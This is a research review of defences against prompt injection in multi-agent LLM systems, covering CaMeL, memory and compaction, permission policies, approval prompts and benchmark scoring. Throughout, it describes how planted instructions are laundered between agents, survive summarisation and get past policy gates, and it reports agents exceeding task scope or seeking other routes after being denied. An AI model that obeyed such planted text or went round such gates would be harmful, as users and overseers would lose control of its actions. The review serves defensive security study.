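### Why the guarantee does not carry over

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the failure is general in systems whose agents form a tree. The user talks only to the agent at the top, and every other agent has exactly one parent, which calls it and acts as its user. They show that any such system with at least two agents and at least one ordinary tool with untrusted results lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has control-flow integrity.

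The proof needs an assumption about how flexible the agents are, which the paper calls the expressivity assumption. It has two parts:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
- For any agent, any two of its tools and any arguments q, some instruction makes the agent call one tool with q and then call the other with arguments that depend on the result. A child agent counts as a tool here, and both calls may go to the same tool.

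If an agent with the untrusted tool has a child, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and then send the child a request that depends on the result. The child's plan then depends on untrusted data. If the agent has a parent instead, some instruction makes the parent ask the agent for the tool's result and then call the agent again with a request that depends on the answer. The agent's second plan then depends on untrusted data. Every agent in a system of two or more has a parent or a child, so at least one of these cases always applies.

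The assumption is mild for general-purpose assistants, since "look this up and ask the other agent to act on it" is an ordinary request. However, the claim establishes only that some request breaks the guarantee, not how often real requests do.

The argument also depends on requests between agents being free text. If a child accepts only one of five fixed commands, untrusted data could influence which command the parent sends, but the child's five possible plans would be fixed in advance, and choosing among them is branch steering. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat a choice between two prewritten requests in the same way. A narrow interface between agents can therefore preserve control-flow integrity, but it removes most of the flexibility that makes delegation useful.

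### The MultiAgentDojo test

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo, a test for groups of agents, to measure how often laundering happens. They kept its 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals but divided the tools in each setting among two to four specialist agents under an orchestrator. The office setting, for example, has separate agents for email, calendar and files. Undefended agents completed 71.7% of the user tasks on average, compared with 71.0% in the original, so the change did not make the tasks harder.

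The team then tested each of five models on 949 attack cases in three set-ups: without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent separately, and with multi-CaMeL, the team's extension that keeps labels intact between agents. It configured no security policies because any choice of rules would have been arbitrary. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
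|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The rates for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with CaMeL in each agent correspond to about nine successful attacks out of 4,745 across all models. All of them involved boundary laundering. In one, the user wanted to send two colleagues feedback on their websites, and one site contained a planted instruction to send someone a malicious link. The orchestrator included the feedback in its request to the Slack agent, whose planner added the message with the malicious link.

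The nine successful attacks show that the failure happens outside a purpose-built demonstration, but they don't measure how often a determined attacker would succeed. The attacks come from a single-agent benchmark and were not written to spread from one agent to another. The GPT-5.5 results provide little evidence about the architecture, since no attack worked on that model even without protection. The 95% confidence interval for each zero in the table extends to 0.4%, so the difference between 0.2% and 0.0% matters less than why the nine attacks succeeded.

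### A separate channel for data

Multi-CaMeL repairs the failure by splitting each call between agents into two parts. The message is a natural-language instruction that the child's planner reads. The variables are stored values that the child's program can use but its planner cannot see. The last line of the orchestrator's plan becomes:

```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the stored summary to Julie on Slack.",
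    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The child's program fetches the summary by name while it runs, as it would handle a tool result. An instruction planted in the summary can still distort the text Julie receives, but it can't add an email.

The orchestrator's model is instructed to separate the two parts, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it doing so correctly. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, even if the operator trusts that tool's results. It also keeps each variable's capabilities when the variable passes from one agent to another, so a policy in the child agent can still check them.

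The argument for the guarantee starts with the top agent's plan, which depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Each call to a child carries a message that no tool result has influenced, so the child's plan also depends only on trusted information. Replacing each call with the child's plan, all the way down the tree, gives one plan for the whole system that depends only on trusted information, as control-flow integrity requires.

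The proof assumes that the interpreter enforces the rule about messages perfectly. The current software inherits CaMeL's missing tag for skipped branches, so a message that depends on untrusted data could in principle get through. The tests also ran without policies, so they don't show how well the preserved capabilities work in practice.

CaMeL itself lowers task completion, and keeping the labels lowers it only slightly further. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for an orchestrator and four specialists, multi-CaMeL's completion rate was 3.2 points lower on average than that of separate CaMeL agents, and 0.85 points lower for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The uncertainty ranges overlapped for every model.

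Some failures came from specialist agents that could not find records for the requested machine or dates and returned records for a nearby machine or period instead. The parent's planner had written its program before the answer arrived, so the program often continued as if the data were right. No attacker was involved, but an attacker who can make the correct records unavailable might be able to cause the same substitution.

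### Systems that are not trees

The proof for multi-CaMeL covers only trees, where each agent has at most one parent. If several parents can call the same agent, designers must decide whether it remembers earlier conversations. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest starting a fresh session for each new parent, since the history may contain text derived from untrusted data. Otherwise, one parent's data could reach the planner while the agent works for another parent.

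Agents that exchange messages as equals, write to a shared store or pass information in a circle are harder still. These systems may have no top agent whose request the other agents can treat as trusted, and no clear point at which to separate instructions from data. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose that information in these systems must not become more trusted merely by passing from one agent to another, but they leave enforcement to future work.

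A cryptographic signature on a message between agents proves which agent sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but the sender may have copied the content from a hostile web page. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) therefore proposes attaching the verified source to the message as a provenance label, which the receiving agent carries into its memory and checks before any protected operation. The label would also have to record where the sender got the content, because the text laundered in the job applicant example would arrive with a valid signature from the orchestrator.

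### Memory that lasts between requests

An agent with a memory can store untrusted data and later read it back as trusted. Girrens and Wang distinguish two attacks. In a delayed planning attack, a planted instruction stays in memory until a later request brings it into the planner's context. In a delayed execution attack, the agent stores a value, such as an account number from an invoice, and a later plan passes it to a tool.

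SPA shows later planners only a description of each stored value, which protects them only if the description does not come from the stored text. If a model wrote the description after reading a stored invoice, for instance, the description would be as untrusted as the invoice.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on a version of AgentDojo in which later requests depend on the results of earlier ones. With its label checks on, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 35.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 62.5% without the checks. Hiding the stored values caused little of that loss. When a later request needed a stored result that was available, the agent retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the checks and 95.4% without them.

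Memories that a model writes in its own words are harder to label. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of this problem from the same year. In one, Yedidel Louck shows that an agent's own summary, a trusted tool that repeats an attacker's text, and fabricated corroboration can each give untrusted content a trusted origin in long-term memory. He proves that no defence based on the content or its later history is sound against this, so the system has to record the origin when it writes the memory. Other studies found that condensing memories can keep a claim but drop the limits on who may act on it, and that agents sometimes record permissions nobody gave them, even without an attacker.

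### Summaries that take the user's place

When a conversation grows longer than a model can take in, the software around the agent asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex. In every one, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user, so any text it quotes from a web page or an attacker appears to come from the user.

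This matters most for systems that derive permissions from the user's request. Progent, for example, has a model write its rules from the request, normally once per session. Fei and colleagues had it write new rules for every request, because the agent completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions with fixed rules, compared with 41 when the rules were updated. Their results therefore apply to this more usable version. The summary could not change a policy fixed at the start of the session.

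In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice contained. The notice, written by the attacker, gave a different account number but contained no instructions. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Rules derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of sessions when one model wrote the rules and 59% when another did. Rules derived from the user's own messages never allowed it. An agent acting on the summary and the rules derived from it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

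Better summaries only partly help. Recent models flagged a planted instruction as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number, but they rarely flagged a number that the attacker had presented as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system whose input shows nothing about who wrote which part beyond the text itself:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here p_L is the probability that the system allows a payment to the account in a genuine record, and p_A is the same probability for a forged one. P_L and P_A are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If the attacker copies the format and typical values of genuine notices, the distance is 0, and the system will allow forged payments as often as genuine ones.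 Even a stronger model could not do better without knowing who wrote each notice, and the system discarded that information during compaction.

CaMeL was much less vulnerable, because it attaches authority to individual values instead of deriving it from the latest message. But after compaction it still carried out the attacker's action in 3 of 36 banking runs, compared with none when the team removed the planted text from the summary. This probably happened because the privileged model treated the summary as the user's request, so the planted text could influence the plan in the same way as pasted text.

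In Fei and colleagues' remedy, the agent still works from the summary, but the permission system receives only the user's own messages, word for word. The software adds a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and signs the complete ordered list at each compaction. If a message is missing, altered, repeated or out of order, the system grants no permissions, so an attacker who tampers with the messages can block the agent but can't influence the permission rules.

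In 40 attacked runs, no attacker action succeeded while the agent read the summary and the gate supplied the permissions. Seven succeeded when the summary took the user's place and there was no gate. The gate had little effect on task completion, as the agent completed 19 tasks with it and 18 when the team only relabelled the summary as a tool result. The gate also withstood eight attacks designed against it. All these tests replayed benchmark sessions, and the team has not yet built the gate into a working product.

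OpenAI has made a simpler change to Guardian, the Codex component that reviews risky actions, so that it now attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. When Fei and colleagues rewrote a stored summary to falsely describe the user as wanting to pay the attacker, the older version approved 5 of 33 attempts and the newer one approved none. But their own version of such a filter failed when old messages were restored from a file the agent could edit, because the filter relied on the file's record of who had written them.

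Claude Code loads a file of project instructions as a user message at the start of each session, and an agent with permission to edit that file can change it. It also starts each helper agent with a request that the parent agent wrote, delivered as if it came from a user. Fei and colleagues confirmed that arrangement in 78 helper transcripts but did not test attacks through it. Text the user pastes would also pass their gate, since the software tags whatever the user sends.

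## Security policies that permit too much, and approvals given without reading

Even when every label is correct, the security policy determines whether a tool call goes ahead. Someone has to write that policy, and the user has to judge any call that the policy sends to them for approval.

### Two rules for one email

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the file it sends to the auditor. The final call looks acceptable by itself because the user approved the auditor and the email tool is permitted.

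An agent running CaMeL can leak the same rows. Its plan might read:

```
rows    = read_invoices()
summary = ask_quarantined("What is the total owed to each supplier?", rows)
send_email(to="auditor@example.com", body=summary)
```

Suppose planted text in a vendor's note makes the quarantined model return the rows instead of the totals. The plan runs unchanged, and the interpreter correctly records that `summary` depends on the invoices, which only the company's staff may read. Whether the email is sent then depends on the email tool's rule, which could require a trusted recipient, as in Willison's example, or a recipient who may read everything the message draws on.

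| Email | The recipient must be trusted | The recipient must be allowed to read every source |
|---|---|---|
| Totals to the auditor, as the user asked | Sent | Blocked |
| Raw rows to the auditor | Sent | Blocked |
| Raw rows to an address in a vendor's note | Blocked | Blocked |
| Totals to a colleague in accounts whom the user named | Sent | Sent |

The first rule never checks the message body, so it lets the raw rows through even though every tag is correct. The second rule stops the leak but also blocks the email the user wanted, because the totals inherit the restrictions on the rows. Neither rule can distinguish the first two emails, because they have the same recipient, sources and permitted readers.

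An operator could separate them by adding up the rows with ordinary code and declaring that the auditor may read the output. Deliberately letting more people read a value is called declassification, the private-data counterpart of endorsement. This is reasonable here because the code returns only sums, whatever the vendor's note contains, whereas the quarantined model might return anything. But someone has to foresee the need for each release.

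Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces a document's ancestry through a whole run and checks the outcome against the user's original restriction. If its records are incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown", and the system blocks those calls as well as the violations. The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations on the team's own benchmark. Letting the monitor block calls reduced the share of harmful actions that took effect from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

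Small tests may not show whether a policy is too loose or too strict. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a system that checks an agent's actions against rules in a logic language, and compares two policies for an agent that reads classified files and sends email. The first lets the agent read files only up to its own clearance and email only people with at least that clearance. The second lets the agent read anything but blocks email to outsiders once the agent has taken in both untrusted and sensitive data. Each policy stopped a planted instruction in all five trials and let a legitimate email through.

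The two policies still differ on emails that the test left out. Under the first, an agent with top-secret clearance could not send even a lunch menu to a colleague who lacks that clearance. Under the second, planted text might still make the agent send a secret file to the wrong person inside the organisation, because the rule covers only outsiders.

In a wider test on AgentDojo, *Bounded Agents* (2026) fed the attacker's tool calls directly to an enforcement layer. Eighteen attacks succeeded, four of them because the policy had no rule for a particular combination of actions.

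The number of policies also grows. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, expect administrators to define hundreds or thousands of rules about data flow, and possibly millions if individual users can set rules for their own data. Tallam and Miller warn that companies with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent policy functions. They recommend a declarative policy language with shared modules, such as one rule for "share only within our domain" that many tools can import. Summers and colleagues would put the rules in the database, so they apply to every agent that uses it. In one of their examples, when a member of the public runs a query, a rule drops any result row that draws on data from fewer than three people.

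Both proposals reduce repetition, but they don't help a policy author decide whether a rule is too loose. Operators will probably notice overly strict rules first because those block wanted work, while a loose rule may cause no trouble until an attacker uses it.

### What the checks cost

Garby and colleagues measured how CaMeL's own rules affect task completion on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with three attempts at each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 attempts with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. With Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 with the checks off and 18 with them on. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence intervals for these figures overlap. The effect is clearer in the larger set of runs under attack, where completion fell from 71.1% to 30.0% with GPT-5.2 and from 72.2% to 41.5% with MiMo-v2.5, although not all of those runs finished.

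Other systems lose a similar amount of utility when they enforce security policies. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a Haskell agent framework, which completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

FORGE compares a strict and a looser policy in the same enforcement system, with GPT-4o as the agent. The strict policy, modelled on FIDES, refuses any consequential call once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. The looser one checks, for each action, whether the user requested its effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so the agent can still act after reading untrusted content.

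| System and tasks | Completed without policies | Completed with policies |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard, Slack | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| FORGE with the strict policy, all four AgentDojo suites | 83.7% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with the looser policy, all four AgentDojo suites | 83.7% | 62.5% |

Both FORGE policies kept the attack success rate below 1%, compared with 14.1% for an agent whose only defence was a repeated reminder of the user's request. In this test, the looser policy's task completion rate was 29 percentage points higher, with almost no loss of security. The strict policy's 33.2% completion rate probably understates what FIDES can do, because the test used AgentDojo's standard agent, which does not hide untrusted results in variables as FIDES does. AgentDojo's attackers also mostly want actions that the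 user never requested, which suits the looser policy. An altered invoice would be a harder test, because the user did request the payment.

The losses are largest when a task needs a value from an untrusted source. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule that blocks any transfer whose recipient or amount came from untrusted data. A rule of this kind blocked both Northside invoices.

Published completion rates sometimes leave out the effect of security policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests with an empty policy, so the drop in completion rate they measured came from isolation alone. An operator who expects both that completion rate and the protection of policies would overestimate the agent.

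Policies do not always reduce completion. FORGE also tested three models on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Enforcing the companies' own rules raised the share of completed tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. A correct result in these tasks has to follow the rules, for instance by refusing a cancellation that the airline's terms do not allow. When a rule blocked an action, the agent also received the reason and could try again. The tests included no attacker, so they show only that rules do little to reduce completion when they forbid nothing the task needs.

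*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, reports that agents look for another route after being denied permission. If the rules are loose, that route may be a harmful call that nobody thought to forbid. The paper also reports that agents can exceed the scope of a task without crossing any permission boundary.

### When untrusted text states the next step

Some tasks require the agent to act on a document's contents, such as paying a friend using the bank details on the friend's website, doing what an email asks, or following the instructions in a file. A rule that bars untrusted data from consequential tool calls makes these tasks impossible, even when the document contains no attack. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field and say nobody has a principled account of which such tasks can be made secure.

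A plan written in advance can handle the friend's bank details because the planner has enough information to include steps for getting an account number and making a payment. Following a file's instructions is harder to plan because the tools needed depend on the file's contents. One task in the tests by Garby and colleagues told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a small interpreter, a loop that read each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. With the policy checks off, planted instructions succeeded in two runs of this task.

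That agent still had control-flow integrity as Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, because the user's request alone determined the program. But the program contained a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. Control-flow integrity therefore gives almost no protection when the fixed program follows whatever instructions a document contains.

Designers can refuse such tasks, write an exception into the plan, or ask the user. Garby and colleagues tested exceptions with Randori, the agent they wrote in LLMbda. Its planner can endorse an untrusted value in the plan before the agent has read anything. Without this option, Randori completed 30 of 48 attempts instead of 36 with Qwen3.7-plus, and 26 instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5.

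With endorsement available, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both with the same task and the same attack. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Without endorsement, the agent blocked the attack, but it could not have paid a legitimate bill either. The number of successes is low mostly because few of the benchmark's attacks target a document that the user has told the agent to obey, so an operator whose agent pays bills from files all day should expect more successful attacks.

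Endorsement is guaranteed not to make private data public, and Garby and colleagues point out that the surrounding software can restrict its use. But nothing in LLMbda itself stops a careless planner from endorsing every value it needs.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL and RTBAS, another system that tracks data labels, both rely on asking the user for approval. This works well for a meeting request, because the user can see who is inviting them and when the meeting is. It works less well for a payment, because a user who asked the agent to find an account number usually doesn't know the right one.

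### Approval fatigue

The CaMeL paper acknowledges, in a passage that Willison quotes, that the system "suffers from users needing to codify and specify security policies and maintain them". It adds that user fatigue makes it hard to balance security with convenience. By fatigue it means that people who have to approve one action after another start to say yes without reading.

Willison objects to anything that requires users to think about security policies. He writes that it makes him "deeply nervous", because he still finds the permission system of Amazon's cloud service confusing after two decades in application security. He adds that even cautious people can be fooled, and cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while tired from a flight.

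Reports about coding agents give some evidence of how users review agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 such reports and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval. Without it, the paper explains, one session can produce hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user who approves running `setup.py` authorises whatever code that file contains.

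Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured approvals directly in a study of 113 participants, none of whom worked in software. Each supervised the same simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, including email, an airport trip and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

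Participants in the first group decided on every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven out-of-scope actions. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

| | Asked about every action | Model chose what to refer | Participant's own rules |
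|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-scope prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The self-written rules protected people least. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions during the day, and they then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants in all three groups reported similar levels of control, so they did not seem to notice the difference.

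In the second group, the model caught every out-of-scope action and cut the prompts by almost half, but participants still approved 46.1% of those actions, no fewer than in the group that saw all 18 prompts. Fewer prompts alone did not make people read more critically, at least over a session of about 11 minutes.

The study has several limits. It was a scripted simulation run by one author, with nothing at stake for the participants. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. The agent overstepped on its own, with no attacker trying to look convincing. Approval also depended on the action. In the group that saw every prompt, 88.2% approved an unrequested call to the airline's airport desk to confirm a flight, but only 20.6% approved a public post about the trip. An attacker who can make a harmful action look like a helpful extra might therefore win approval more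 often than the average rates.

### Fewer and more informative prompts

Willison hopes that well-chosen defaults and a clear interface could make CaMeL practical for ordinary users. Hossain and colleagues tested the interface part of this idea with 80 unpaid volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. A quarter of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action, another quarter also saw the exact arguments of the tool call, and the third group also saw the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps.

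The last group used the team's own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It contains the same facts as the log and adds a sentence connecting them, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. The sentence comes from records of what the tools did, so the agent's account of its actions cannot mislead the reader.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Honest requests approved | Median time per decision |
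|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the gain from organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point advantage to a 3.8-point disadvantage. Where a violation depended on several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each design. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

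Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of harmful requests. If an attacker could trigger five such requests and the decisions were independent, at least one would be approved about 75% of the time with the ledger and 98% with the short description. Decisions by the same careful person are not independent, so the real figures would probably be lower, but limiting repeated requests seems worthwhile with any prompt.

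The better prompts also have drawbacks when attacks are rare. Out of every 1,000 honest requests, people would wrongly refuse about 83 with the short description and 142 with the ledger. At the median times, a hundred prompts a day would take roughly 27 minutes with the short description and 55 with the ledger. Informative prompts are therefore practical only if they appear rarely, which is a reason to set good defaults. Tallam and Miller suggest confirming only actions that change something or reach outsiders, but they report no user test of this. The experiment can't show how people behave after weeks of almost entirely honest requests, since half of its requests were harmful and each volunteer saw only 12.

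A system might instead learn its defaults from a user's past approvals. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Rules learned from such approvals would turn a tired user's decisions into standing permissions.

### Rules written by a language model

In Progent, a language model uses the user's request to write a policy that limits which tools the agent can call and with what arguments. For a request to pay the rent, the policy might allow one transfer to the landlord's account and forbid all others. Ordinary code then checks every call against the policy, so a planted instruction can't influence the check itself.

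Progent can update the policy during a task, since the agent may need new permissions as it learns more. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the proposed policy with the current one. Any update that would allow new actions needs someone's approval, so a user who accepts every proposed change removes the safeguard.

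The Progent paper reports that the system cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. It also reports that attacks aimed at the model that updates the policy succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time when a simulated user approved every change.

Narisetty and colleagues at the security vendor LaunchSafe published an independent reproduction in June 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer, and let updates widen the policy. They ran the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites three times. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a harmless step that had already been authorised, to try to get the policy model to add it to the allowed actions.

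| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent with adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

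On the banking and Slack tasks, Progent reduced the mean attack success rate from 38.7% to 6.4%, and the adaptive attack did no better than the ordinary one, at 4.0%. The office tasks add little to this result, because the small model did not follow the planted text even without a defence.

The defence roughly halved completion on the Slack and office tasks but did not reduce it on banking. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, to write and update the policy.

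The adaptive result is weak evidence that Progent resists a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues used one hand-written template, and they suggest that disguising the action as routine may have made the agent less likely to carry it out, which would lower the success rate whether or not the defence worked. They did not try an attack optimised against the model's internals. They describe the results as preliminary, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Rules written by a stronger model might resist attacks better, or fail in other ways.

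They also mention an attack they did not run, in which the attacker reaches the goal through calls the policy already allows. Choi and colleagues' data attacks are similar, since they corrupt the arguments of calls the agent was going to make anyway. Some of these attacks got past Progent, whose rules cover a tool's name and the form of its arguments but not the source of a value.

A model can also misjudge what a tool does. Yan built a separate component in which a language model reads each tool's description and sorts the tool into categories such as spending or deleting, so that one plain-language rule can cover many tools. The user study did not use this component. Its labels matched the full set chosen by human reviewers for 69 of 100 tools it had not seen before.

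In a simulation where the user had forbidden a whole category of tools, the component failed to stop 14% of them and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan did not test descriptions written to deceive the model, and concludes that the component is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

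## What the published tests count as a successful attack

Attacks that change a value, influence which branch runs or leak a bit work against isolation designs, yet the published attack success rates for CaMeL, FIDES and LLMbda's agent are at or near zero. These findings are compatible because a benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the attack is in its set and reaches a goal that its scoring code checks. Most of the published figures come from AgentDojo, whose attacks are mainly planted instructions.

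### How AgentDojo scores a run

AgentDojo simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office. Each setting has its own user tasks and attack goals, and a test case pairs one task with one goal. The benchmark plants instructions to carry out the attack goal in a tool result that the agent will read during the task.

| Setting | User tasks | Attack goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
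| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Office | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

The first release had 629 cases. Later versions have 949 because the office setting grew from six attack goals to 14.

When a run ends, ordinary code checks whether the attacker's goal came about, for example whether the bank now shows a transfer to the attacker's account. Separate code checks the user's task. *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, mainly counts targeted success, meaning that the agent carried out the action the attacker chose. It treats stopping the user's task as a weaker form of attack. These choices determine which of the surviving attacks can show up in the results:

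| Surviving attack | What the score can record |
|---|---|
| A changed value | A success if the value completes one of the 35 goals, such as paying the attacker. A tenfold overpayment to the right supplier need not match any of them. |
| Misleading text | A success in a few travel cases, if certain words appear in the agent's answer |
| A leaked bit | Nothing, because the code examines the outcome of one run and has no observer who counts or times events |
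| A steered branch | A success if the branch completes a goal. A dead end appears only as an unfinished user task. |
| A careless approval | Nothing, because no person takes part |

The checks are also sometimes wrong. According to *Bounded Agents*, an injected tool call can run and still not count as a successful attack because another condition for the attack was not met. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) audited AgentDojo runs and found 11 transfers or redirected payments to the attacker's account that the official code had missed, a miss rate of about 15%.

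The travel tasks produce the opposite error, because an agent that quotes hotel reviews word for word can trigger a check that looks for the attacker's words. Garby and colleagues report that this explains one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's evaluation and the only failure of TACIT, an agent framework written in Scala. The FIDES team also discounted a case of this kind. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) reports that its system's only AgentDojo failures were in the travel tasks, and likewise classes them as out of scope. Excluding these cases is reasonable for systems that guard tool calls, because a tool policy does not control the agent's wording, but it removes from the total the few cases that come close to testing misleading text.

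### No successes in 949 cases

When Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successful attack on multi-CaMeL in 949 cases, they gave a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.4%, because a true rate slightly above zero could easily produce the same result. The usual method for such results is the Wilson interval. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, states its endpoints as the values of p that satisfy

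(p̂ − p)² = z² p(1 − p) / N

where p̂ is the observed success rate, N is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% coverage. When p̂ is zero, the upper endpoint simplifies to

p = z² / (N + z²)

For 949 attempts this is 3.84 / 952.84, or about 0.4%. The same formula gives very different limits for other zeros in this literature:

| Test with no successful attack | Cases | Upper end of the 95% interval |
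|---|---|---|
| Multi-CaMeL, each model | 949 | 0.4% |
| COBRA on STEER-Bench | 199 | 1.9% |
| One pass through AgentDojo's banking cases | 144 | 2.6% |
| The OMNI-Leak attack on CaMeL agents | 5 | 43% |

A single success barely raises an attack's measured success rate in a large test. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports one stock attack that worked once in 949 cases, a rate of 0.11% with an interval from 0.02% to 0.59%.

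The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and share one underlying success rate. AgentDojo's cases reuse the same 97 tasks and 35 goals, so a defence that stops a goal once will often stop it everywhere. If the 35 goals were the independent units, the upper end for a perfect result would be about 10%. *Cortex* also warns in general terms about correlated attempts. The cases vary in difficulty too. More than half come from the office setting, where Narisetty and colleagues found that their small undefended model read the planted text and ignored it. On the older version of that setting, the model could complete only three of the six attack goals even when directly asked to.

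More importantly, the interval applies only to attacks like those in the sample. An attacker who has read about branch steering has no reason to choose cases at random from AgentDojo, so the 0.4% is not an upper bound on how often a false cookie notice or an altered invoice would work.

### Zeros that come from the model

A zero attack success rate also needs to be compared with the undefended agent's rate. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested an authorisation gateway on 20 banking cases with two current models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The attack failed on both models even without a defence, so the gateway's zero was no improvement. The gateway also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used older models for its main results because newer ones have probably been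 trained on the standard attack wording.

Yin compared two defences that both reduced successful attacks to zero. The first was a prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in outside content. The second was a gate that allowed a risky call only if the platform had recorded the user's confirmation. Under adaptive attack, the model behind the gate proposed the harmful call in 53.3% of cases, and the gate blocked it every time. The model with the prompt proposed it in 36.7% of cases, but these calls had no effect because the model left the arguments incomplete, so the prompt's result depends on how one model behaves under one prompt.

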